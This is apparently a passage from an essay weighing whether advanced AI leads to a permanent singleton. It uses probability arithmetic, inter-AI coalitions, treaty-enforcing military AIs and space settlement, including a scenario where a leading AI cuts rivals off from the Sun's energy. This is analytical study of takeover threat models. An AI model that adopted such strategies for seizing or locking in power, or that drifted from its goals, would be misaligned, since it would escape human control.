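The conclusion follows if the yearly chance of consolidation stays the same. At 0.1 per cent a year, there is a 63 per cent chance of a singleton within 1,000 years and a 99 per cent chance within 5,000. But if the yearly chance is 0.1 per cent in the first century and then halves every century, the chance that a singleton ever forms is only 18 per cent, however long the world lasts. A singleton becomes certain only if the sum of the yearly chances grows without limit.

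Several things could make consolidation less and less likely. In a comment on the essay, Hoffman imagines a few large AI companies that rent out many weaker AIs. Any company would gain by putting all its resources into a single powerful system, but its rivals' AIs would notice and work together to stop it. MacAskill suggests that countries could make treaties permanent by training all their military and police AIs to uphold them, provided each side could inspect the other's systems. Millidge's opposing coalitions might also last indefinitely, especially if growth brings diminishing returns.

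In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi considers how the world could avoid a future that competition produces and almost nobody would have chosen. A world government could in principle prevent this, as could strong coordination among many states or a strong advantage for defenders. If that coordination or advantage lasted, people could have much of the stability they might want from a singleton without creating one.

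The other half of Hoffman's claim, that singletons are always stable, assumes the point in dispute. Suppose a world with several powers has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of becoming a singleton, and a singleton has a 1 per cent chance each year of breaking up. In the long run, the world will spend about 9 per cent of its time under a singleton. If the yearly chance of breaking up is 0.01 per cent instead, the figure rises to about 91 per cent. It reaches 100 per cent only if singletons never break up.

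Hoffman relies on an established singleton's power to suppress rivals, but also assumes that agents with the same goals coordinate so well that they amount to one agent. That assumption rules out the internal conflicts that Tivy expects. However, Hoffman lists a stable balance among several AIs as a possible outcome, and so doesn't treat a singleton as inevitable.

### Settlements in space

Distance makes it much harder for one government to rule everyone. Bostrom notes that many singletons could exist in the universe if they were too far apart to affect one another. Light takes more than four years to reach the nearest star and about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so a central government couldn't respond to a distant rebellion in time. It would have to send out AIs that shared its goals and rely on those goals not changing.

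That reliance becomes riskier as the number of settlements grows. Suppose an AI governs each of a million star systems, and each AI has a one-in-ten-billion chance every year of abandoning its original goals. The chance that at least one will do so within 10,000 years is then 63 per cent.

Millidge thinks war over such distances would mostly favour defenders with enough time to prepare. Once an AI had held a region for a few million years, others could probably never take it. A leader might therefore gain nearly all of the reachable universe without destroying its rivals on Earth, if it could stop them from launching self-copying probes, perhaps by cutting them off from most of the Sun's energy.

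The ban would have to last until the leader's own settlements were secure, which Millidge estimates could take thousands or even millions of years. To have a 90 per cent chance of lasting a million years, its chance of failing each year could be no more than about one in ten million. Even a brief failure might ruin it. MacAskill estimates that sending small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy, and to other galaxies, would take as much energy as the Sun emits in minutes or hours. A rival capturing a thousandth of the Sun's output could collect an hour's worth of the full output in about six weeks.

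Goldstein and Salib doubt that whoever arrives first in space would keep its share. Standard Oil and U.S. Steel once had enormous advantages, but neither dominates world markets today. Owners trade, inventors find substitutes, and governments break up monopolies. These forces depend on other parties having something to offer or enough power to enforce the law, and under a singleton they might have neither. MacAskill also expects the first division of star systems to influence the final one very strongly, even if the owners trade.

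Easy defence could make a balance of power permanent too. Castles and trenches protected defenders only until someone invented a way to overcome them, but once no important weapons were left to invent, the defenders' advantage might never end. If several powers held star systems at that point, none could conquer the rest. If one power held them all, any settlement that broke away could remain independent, though it would have as little chance of conquering its neighbours.
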